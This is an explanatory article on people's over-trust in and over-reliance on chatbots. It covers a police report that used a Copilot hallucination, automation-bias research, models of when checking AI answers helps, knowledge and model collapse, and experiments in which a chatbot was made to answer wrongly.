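# Over-trust in language models and its effect on the quality of human work

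## What over-trust in a chatbot is and how it is measured

Over-trust in a language model is the habit of trusting its answers more than they deserve and then relying on them. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot lets people use one through conversation. People ask chatbots for facts, advice, summaries, drafts and computer code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than four years later, around half of American adults used chatbots, and 24 per cent used them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Because many of the answers are good, people can make mistakes by rejecting right answers as well as by accepting wrong ones.

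In October 2025, West Midlands Police were advising the Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham, England, which gives the city council safety advice on large events, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. In its written report of 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot. His source, an interviewee from the force, called it a hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false content that a language model produces.

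Senior officers then defended the report. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), from a Home Affairs Committee inquiry, records that the chief constable first said the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping" and later from a Google search, before he wrote to correct himself. His staff had not told him about Copilot. The committee concluded that the force had skipped even basic checks. Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026) records the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asking in the Commons why nobody had telephoned the Metropolitan Police about the match. A call would have exposed the error at once.

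The invented match did not cause the ban on Maccabi's supporters, which the advisory group had already decided on 16 October. However, the committee found other material from an AI search in a police letter of 10 October. Cooke blamed confirmation bias for the slant of the force's evidence, and several of the errors he listed had nothing to do with Copilot. In August 2026 a staff member was under investigation for allegedly taking inaccurate material from AI searches and doing nothing to keep it out of briefings. The police watchdog, IOPC (2026), had not yet reached a finding on the allegation.

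### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, and an observer can record it regardless of what the person says about trust. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Trust and reliance often differ. For example, someone short of time may paste in an answer she half doubts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system.

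Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this pairing to a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the person accepts it or rejects or ignores it.

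| | Person follows the answer | Person rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers have studied over-reliance (the bottom left cell) more than under-reliance (the top right). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers with objective measures of reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, although ten used a related measure of how often people give up a wrong answer for good advice. Under-reliance can do real harm where the AI is strong. In studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, people working with a highly accurate system did worse than the system alone, partly because they overrode it when it was right. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making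 with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, collects these examples and suggests that people underestimate such systems and want to contribute something themselves.

### Why a high follow rate proves nothing

The follow rate is the share of consulted AI answers that people adopt. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 of them right. Anna adopts 88 of the right answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. Ben checks nothing and adopts 90 answers at random, on average 81 right and 9 wrong. Both have a follow rate of 90 per cent, even though only Anna can tell a good answer from a bad one.

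Write *p* for the share of answers that are right, *R* for the follow rate on right answers and *W* for the follow rate on wrong ones. Then

overall follow rate = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

When *p* is 0.9, a tenth of the answers are wrong, so raising *W* from zero to one would increase the overall rate by only ten percentage points. The overall rate becomes less informative as chatbots improve, because careful and careless users of an accurate chatbot will both accept nearly everything. The gap between *R* and *W* is more informative, at about 78 points for Anna and zero for Ben.

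Even separate rates leave a problem, because agreeing with an answer is different from relying on it. A person who already knew the capital of Peru has not relied on a chatbot that also names Lima. Most experimenters therefore ask for the person's own answer first, show the AI's answer, and then allow a change; 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used some such sequence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what can then happen when exactly one of the two is right:

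- The person starts right, the AI is wrong, and the person holds firm (correct self-reliance) or gives way (over-reliance).
- The person starts wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches (correct AI reliance) or holds firm (incorrect self-reliance).

Two ratios summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is the share of people with a wrong first answer who switch when given correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of people with a correct first answer who keep it when given wrong advice. An ideal user scores 100 per cent on both.

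Papers disagree about how to count the remaining cases. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer, the older convention counts this as over-reliance. The newer one excludes it because the advice did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Two published rates of "over-reliance" may therefore have different denominators.

Average error rates can also hide large differences between situations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that could consult two AI systems while answering questions. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to gain from correct advice (under-reliance) and were misled in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer (over-reliance). Agreement on a wrong answer made both errors more common. Over-reliance rose above 10 per cent when both systems gave the same wrong answer, and under-reliance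 reached 64.5 per cent when one system repeated a team's own mistake.

A drawback of asking people for a first answer is that it makes them think before they see the AI's reply, which many chatbot users presumably don't do. Someone who asks the chatbot first may never form a view for the answer to change. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The results should also be read with caution because 20 of the 22 papers tested novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

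To behave like Anna, a user needs some clue about which answers to doubt. Calibration is the match between confidence in an answer and the chance that it is right. When a calibrated person feels 80 per cent sure of their answers, about 80 per cent of those answers are right. The same test applies to a chatbot that states how sure it is.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit onwards

Psychologists were studying these errors in aviation well before chatbots existed. Airlines and regulators had automated flight systems to reduce human error, and in the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to describe the new errors that automation introduced. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a false prompt from the system, and errors of omission, in which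 they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

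Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge was on their screen, and only one student followed none. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid increased correct responses by about 11 on the 88 events where it worked and reduced them by about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If it had failed twice as often and the students had behaved the same way, they would have done better without it.

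The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, so a questionnaire on trust would have wrongly suggested that they relied on it too little.

Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, so it may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable more than any effect of the feeling. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signals that had never appeared. *Complacency and bias in human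 use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, later reviewed this research. It links complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, to having several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

### What a language model changes

Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, but a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has to look for a comparable source. The aid in the simulator also dealt with only a handful of known events, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this range encourages the illusion that a chatbot is competent at everything. Its prose is also just as fluent when the content is wrong. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so people can receive such answers without consulting a chatbot.

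The errors come from how the models work. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of internet text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. A false sentence can fit the patterns in that text as well as a true one. Asked about a club's last match in Britain, a model can supply a likely opponent, competition and date whether or not the match took place. Further training can also make a model sound more confident than it should. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which human raters often preferred replies that sounded sure, regardless of whether they were correct. As a result, the wording of replies is poorly calibrated to their accuracy, and users lose the clue that a colleague's hesitation would give them. Liu and colleagues add two other sources of false answers, out-of-date information and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions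 in the material a model reads.

The four-cell table is also hard to apply to chatbots. An aid's prompt is right or wrong, but a page of chatbot advice may contain nine sound claims and a false one, and a user may keep some and rewrite others over several rounds of questions. Omissions are even harder to count. If a summary leaves out an important caveat, the user has no wrong answer to accept or reject, so the omission doesn't affect the follow rate.

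One way to measure over-trust is to plant errors in a chatbot's replies. Liu and colleagues asked 77 people to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using a chatbot whose replies contained plausible falsehoods. They checked how many of the falsehoods reached people's final work, and logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who let many through copied whole sections, and some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the falsehood. The experimenters had told everyone to use the chatbot, which may have raised reliance. A design that scores only planted errors also cannot detect under-reliance.

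Ibrahim and colleagues would go further and judge reliance by outcomes, such as whether the user reached their goal, checking days or weeks later if necessary. This suits questions with no agreed right answer, like career advice, but a person who followed sound advice and had bad luck would count as over-reliant.

### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the table. Theorists assign a loss to each of the four cells and ask when following the AI is the better policy. Experimenters know which answers are wrong, so they can observe all four cells, but those who supply only wrong answers see only the bottom row. When they grade finished work or test skill without the AI, they measure the effects of reliance. Usage logs show whether people accepted an answer but seldom whether it was right, and surveys mostly record how much people trust the AI and what they say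 they do. Auditors of court filings and scientific papers find over-reliance that nobody caught in time, but they have no count of the errors caught earlier. Measurements of web text fall outside the table because they estimate how much AI-written prose is in circulation, whether or not anyone believes it.

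## Theory: when deferring is reasonable, and what happens when everyone does it

A habit of accepting answers may be sensible, even though accepting a wrong answer is a mistake. People have to choose the habit before they know which answers are wrong, and checking also produces errors.

### When checking beats blind acceptance

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, so someone who accepts every answer is also right with probability *a*. Someone who checks the answers rejects wrong ones with probability *d* and right ones with probability *f*. (In terms of follow rates, *d* is 1 − *W* and *f* is 1 − *R*.) After rejecting an answer, she works out her own, which is right with probability *h*.

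Her checking changes the result in only two cases. If the AI is wrong, she rejects its answer and her own is right, she gains a correct answer. This happens with probability (1 − *a*) × *d* × *h*. If the AI is right, she rejects its answer and her own is wrong, she loses one, with probability *a* × *f* × (1 − *h*). Checking therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *h* > *a* × *f* × (1 − *h*).

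Take *d* = 0.202, *f* = 0.073 and *h* = 0.458, values from an experiment in which researchers made a chatbot give wrong answers on purpose. For every 1,000 questions, the formula gives:

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.3 | 19.8 | +26.5 |
| 70% | 27.8 | 27.7 | about 0 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 37.6 | −33.0 |

Checking raises accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when the AI is right half the time, makes no difference when it is right near 70 per cent of the time, and lowers accuracy by about 3.3 points at 95 per cent. The checker is equally careful in each case, but at 95 per cent she has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to change by mistake.

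The condition is easier to interpret as odds:

*a* / (1 − *a*) < (*d* / *f*) × (*h* / (1 − *h*)).

The left side is the odds that the AI is right. On the right, *d*/*f* measures how well the person tells wrong answers from right ones, and the other factor is the odds that her own answer is right. If she rejects answers at random, *d* equals *f* and checking helps only when she is more accurate than the AI. Here she rejects wrong answers 2.8 times as readily as right ones, so checking helps as long as the AI is less than 70 per cent accurate, even though her own answers are right less than half the time. For checking to help with an AI that is 95 per cent accurate, she would need a ratio of more than 22. Anna, who rejected 8 of 10 wrong answers and 2 of 90 right ones, has a ratio of 36. With the same *h*, she would gain from checking any chatbot less than about 97 per cent accurate.

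Telling people to be more sceptical may therefore not help them. If a warning doubles both *d* and *f*, the break-even point stays at 70 per cent, but the loss at 95 per cent doubles.

The calculation uses a single value of *h*, although questions the AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too. A lower *h* on those questions would reduce the number of errors a checker can correct, while a higher *h* on the easier questions would reduce the number of correct answers she changes to wrong ones. The calculation also ignores the time checking takes. At 50 per cent accuracy, she has to check about 38 answers for each extra one she gets right, which may not be worth it.

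The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose the AI is 95 per cent accurate and one of its 50 wrong answers in 1,000 is a fatal drug dose, which we count as 1,000 ordinary errors. The checker has a 9.3 per cent chance of rejecting that answer and finding the right one, so checking it saves the equivalent of about 93 ordinary errors on average. Her checking adds a net 33 errors across the other answers, so checking is better than deferring overall. This holds as long as the fatal answer is at least about 360 times as serious as an ordinary error.

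This argument holds only if the danger comes specifically from the AI's wrong answer. If any wrong answer would be fatal, whoever gives it, a weak checker makes things worse, because the AI's dose was probably right. She would do better to suspend judgement and ask someone who knows. With the AI at 95 per cent accuracy, the same checker would gain 0.6 points instead of losing 3.3 if each rejected answer were referred to a source that is right 95 per cent of the time.

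### Can an AI be an authority?

Philosophers debated a similar question before chatbots existed. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons for or against a claim, rather than be weighed alongside them. This view is called preemption. The main argument for it, which Joseph Raz also made, is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. The bottom row of the table is an example. But the odds formula shows that people who are less accurate than an authority can still improve on its answers if they reject them selectively enough.

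Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". On this view, an authority must be better placed to know something, but it doesn't need to have beliefs or intend to inform anyone. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that high accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and the usual view is that this requires trust between people who can answer for their actions. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises the problem that an opaque AI system can't answer for anything.

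These are good reasons not to treat a chatbot as a colleague, but they don't settle whether to act on its answers. People rely on thermometers because thermometers have a good record, even though they are accountable to nobody. Accountability may still matter indirectly, since a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to admit when she is unsure.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender is the ordinary deference people show to a confident doctor or colleague. They expect that people would follow a confident human adviser in much the same way if the adviser gave the same answers. An experimenter could test this by replacing the chatbot with a person.

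Deferring to a chatbot may be riskier than deferring to a human expert because users get fewer signs of failure. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the norms of their field, and that others can often reconstruct their reasoning. He argues that AI systems lack these markers, and that their general success may lead users to assume the AI has already considered whatever they know themselves. A doctor who abandons her own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict also loses her means of noticing a mistake. Lange overstates the contrast a little, because a chatbot can write that it is unsure, though such wording is a poor guide to accuracy. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and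 people feel they know something without having judged it.

Suppose a chatbot is 99 per cent accurate on half of a user's questions and 50 per cent accurate on the rest. With the values of *d*, *f* and *h* above, she loses about 0.6 points overall if she checks everything. With the same skill at checking, she gains 1.3 points if she can tell which half is which and checks only the unreliable half. A track record averaged over all questions would not help her tell the halves apart, because she needs to know the record on questions like the one in front of her.

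Lange's own proposal is that an AI's answer should count as one reason among others. In practice he would have people defer to a proven system unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

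This is closer to preemption than it sounds, since a user who finds none of the four defers. In the formula, the conditions are ways to raise *d* more than *f*. They suit Lange's example of a system that comes close to deserving deference, a medical imaging system with a defined task and clinical trials behind it. He thinks few current systems qualify. A general chatbot has no validated domain to compare a question with, so its users must rely mostly on disagreement and what they already know. People who ask a chatbot because they know nothing about a subject can rely only on disagreement.

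Lange also expects his rule to protect expertise, because experts must stay alert for the four conditions. But if the conditions seldom arise, people may stop looking for them. The students in Skitka's study missed gauge readings they had been told were always accurate.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

An AI's errors affect each person who defers to it. When many people defer to the same system, they also lose the protection that comes from making different mistakes.

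Imagine that three people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. Now give them a chatbot that is right 85 per cent of the time. Anyone who adopts its answer becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy depends on how many do so:

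| Voters who defer to the chatbot | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 89.6% |
| One | 91.2% |
| Two or three | 85.0% |

In a group of three, the first person to defer to the model helps the group by adding a more accurate vote that is still independent, but the second harms it, because two identical votes form a majority that the third person can't correct. Larger groups lose more. Eleven independent voters who are each 80 per cent accurate would reach the right answer 98.8 per cent of the time, but if most of them defer, the group's accuracy falls to the model's 85 per cent. Each voter still has a good reason to defer, because doing so raises their own accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent.

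Human errors are never fully independent. People read the same newspapers, and they copy each other. Economists study information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves, so others can't learn from that knowledge either. A popular chatbot makes people's errors even less independent. It also weakens Lange's test of disagreement, because a second opinion adds little if the second person asked the same chatbot. Using a different chatbot helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

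*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that pool what a population believes. In the model, local systems that train on nearby or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. If the AI is retrained too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

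### Knowledge collapse

Deference can make a group's single vote less accurate, and it could, in theory, also cause a group to lose knowledge if the group keeps learning from its own earlier output. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. Archived knowledge is effectively lost if nobody looks it up. Knowledge collapse can happen even if every statement people read is true. In an example of Peterson's reported by The Decoder, a user asks what causes inflation and the chatbot answers "monetary policy". That is a fair answer, but a user who stops there will not learn about other causes.

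Peterson's simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them an incentive to explore neglected tails. They gradually learn which kind of sample is more profitable. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know.

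Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

Much of this follows from Peterson's assumptions. When he let the AI cover two standard deviations instead of 0.75, the effect was minimal. When people learned the value of the full samples faster, this offset some of the discount. Without new generations, the tails still thinned, but the loss did not get worse over time, so the progressive collapse depends on newcomers who mistake what they inherit for everything there is. Peterson suggests that the generations could also stand for layers of AI processing, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. In that case, the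 narrowing could happen quickly.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds a political concern. If a few language models become the main channel for information, their owners gain some of the power that newspapers and broadcasters once had over which issues people think about.

In Peterson's model, people still collect knowledge, but from too narrow a range. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, 2026) consider what happens if people make less effort to learn at all. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. The Stone Center's summary for general readers, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), gives the example of an investor, who has to understand shares and bonds but also her own tolerance for risk. In the model, knowledge of the case is worth nothing without general knowledge.

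People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a hard case helps her patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. She makes the effort for the patient's sake, and her contribution to medicine is a by-product. The AI in the basic model gives advice only about the particular case. The better its advice, the less she gains from working the case out herself, so she puts in less effort and adds less to shared knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

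In symbols, let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, *e* each person's effort, *I* the number of people who pool what they learn, λ the contribution of each unit of effort, and Σ² the amount of change in the world from one period to the next. Then

1 / *X*(next period) = 1 / (*X* + λ × *I* × *e*) + Σ².

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by one per cent. The critical value is 4. When *X* is very small, change erodes it by about Σ²*X*² each period, so keeping it level takes effort proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, so people choose effort proportional to *X* to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, that power is greater than 2. As *X* shrinks, effort then falls faster than the amount needed, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing.

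If ε is below 4, society settles at a single positive level of general knowledge. More accurate AI lowers that level, though it reaches zero only in the limit of perfect advice. If ε is above 4, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. Which one society reaches depends on how much general knowledge it starts with, and the more accurate the AI is, the more it needs to start with to avoid ending up with none. Past a critical accuracy, the outcome with plenty of knowledge disappears, and the change can be sudden.

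Under a technical condition, welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and later falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a rule that adds noise to AI advice to cap its accuracy, if necessary after a period with no AI advice. Better pooling of what people learn, by contrast, always raises welfare in the basic model. The cap would be hard to set because a regulator would not know what level of accuracy causes collapse, and the best level can be fairly close to it. As pooling becomes very effective, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse, and for ε above 4 that fraction is more than 80 per cent.

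The main objection, made by Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. A value above 4 means that people cut their effort by more than 4% for every 1% fall in its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how effort responds to AI accuracy. This would be useful, but it is a different elasticity and can't be compared directly with the threshold of 4.

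They also object that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and so add to public knowledge, which the basic model doesn't allow for. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming identical generations that never overlap. She argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the results about stability.

The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge, which is already untrue in some fields. AI systems now prove new theorems, for example. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that the AI adds its own discoveries to the shared stock of knowledge. Better personal advice still discourages human effort, but knowledge no longer falls to zero. They expect AI discovery to work best where a machine can verify the result, as in games and formal proofs. It would help less in fields where checking a claim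 is slow or expensive.

Another line of theory starts from Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. People can learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort. The first copiers do well because most of the people they copy have current knowledge. As copying spreads, more people copy outdated knowledge, until copying is no better than learning and the average person has gained nothing. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox remained when the AI was added, but it disappeared when people learned for themselves after noticing that something they had copied had failed, even though they did not check everything they copied.

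### Model collapse, and why it is avoidable

The term "knowledge collapse" is adapted from "model collapse", the name Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave to the decline they described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. According to Peterson's summary of the work, which first appeared in 2023, rare material disappeared early and later models converged on a narrow range unlike the original data. He reproduces an example in which a small language model continues a passage about medieval church towers. The first version wrote about architecture, somewhat inaccurately, but by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

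In such experiments each generation's output replaced the previous data. On the real internet, old text mostly stays where it is. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it. For a simple linear model, let *c* be the error after one round of training. After *n* rounds the error is

- *c* × *n* if new data replace old data;
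- *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. Accumulation adds less error because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data. Its noise shifts the model in proportion to that share, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/*i*².

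Small language models behaved the same way. Their error rose from one generation to the next when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the test shows that keeping the original data prevents further drift even when models wrote that data. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the images lost details such as glasses.

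Later theory mostly supports the rebuttal, but with limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when collapse is avoided, a model trained on the accumulated mixture does worse than one trained only on real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed proportion of human data appears not to be enough, and treats the amount required as an open question. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since *Position* (2025) points out that researchers define model collapse so differently that the same results can count as collapse under one definition and not under another.

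Developers have kept producing better models while AI-written text has spread across the web, so the drastic version of model collapse has not happened. But keeping old human text does not fully solve the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested each model against the original data, which never changed. In the knowledge-collapse model, the world changes, so an archive gradually goes out of date and somebody still has to find out what is new.

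### Predictions that evidence can test

The break-even formula predicts that people who often override a very accurate chatbot will do worse than people who accept everything, unless they are unusually good at spotting its errors. Experimenters can test this by measuring *d* and *f* separately, and can use the same two rates to evaluate warnings and training. If both rates rise in proportion, people have become more suspicious without becoming better judges. If users cannot tell where a chatbot is reliable, the two rates should be similar, and people should feel about as confident after accepting a wrong answer as after accepting a right one.

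If a chatbot gives different users the same wrong answers, they should make the same mistakes more often than people who work alone. Their work should also become more alike, even where its average quality improves. Average scores would not show either effect, so researchers have to compare people's answers with one another.

Peterson's theory predicts that rare ideas and sources will become rarer while common ones stay common. Counting AI-written text is an imperfect way to test this prediction. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. The selection of films comes from the model, but an AI-text detector, which analyzes wording, would not flag the article. Conversely, a detector may flag an article whose ideas are the writer's own because she used a chatbot only to polish it.

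The model by Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that people will learn less and share less as AI advice improves. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite work finding that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. That fits the theory, but it would also fit programmers moving the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi say the theory would be refuted if people systematically put the effort they save into other work that the public can learn from. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people across several sites and test what they can still do without the AI.

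## Experiments in which the chatbot is made to be wrong

If people's work gets worse when they use a chatbot, the chatbot may be poor or they may be using it badly. To separate these causes, experimenters secretly instruct the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others, chosen at random, incorrectly. The difference in people's scores between the two sets of questions measures how much the advice sways them, whatever the chatbot's usual accuracy. This design also produces plenty of errors, which a good chatbot would otherwise make too rarely to study.

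### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles each, across three studies and a small side sample. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes a little work. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out how much the ball costs.

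Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs five cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles of this type because many people know the originals.

Each puzzle came with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people could ask anything or ignore. If they asked about the puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, the faulty version would have answered ten cents. Anyone who added up the two prices would have caught the mistake in a few seconds.

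In Study 1, a laboratory experiment, 121 people solved puzzles without a chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were right and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones. The break-even example in the theory section uses these two rates.

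The accuracy figures include puzzles on which people left the chat closed, so they understate the chatbot's effect on those who opened it. If people who left the chat closed did as well as the group without a chatbot, those who opened it solved about 92 per cent of the puzzles with right advice and 19 per cent with wrong advice. On that estimate, right advice led people to solve about 85 per cent of the puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong, and wrong advice led them to miss about 59 per cent of those they would otherwise have got right.

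The 59 per cent measures harm better than the follow rate of 79.8 per cent. The planted error was the one people tend to make anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer alone. The 59 per cent is still a rough estimate, because people who found a puzzle hard may have been more likely to open the chat.

People with access to the chatbot averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for those without, even though it was wrong about half the time. If the two accuracy rates stayed the same, access would lower scores only if the chatbot was right less than about 36 per cent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would average 69 per cent, whereas copying every answer would give them 95 per cent. Most of that shortfall would come from people who never opened the chat. Follow rates don't measure this under-use because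 they count only the answers people consult.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. People without the chatbot were overconfident by about 20 points, and those with it by about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

Psychologists often explain these puzzles with two kinds of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They expected people to rely on it more when they had little time to deliberate, and less when they had a reason to think hard.

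In Study 2, 485 people did the puzzles, and 228 of those people had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which was placed at random and served as a baseline. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they opened the chat.

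| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
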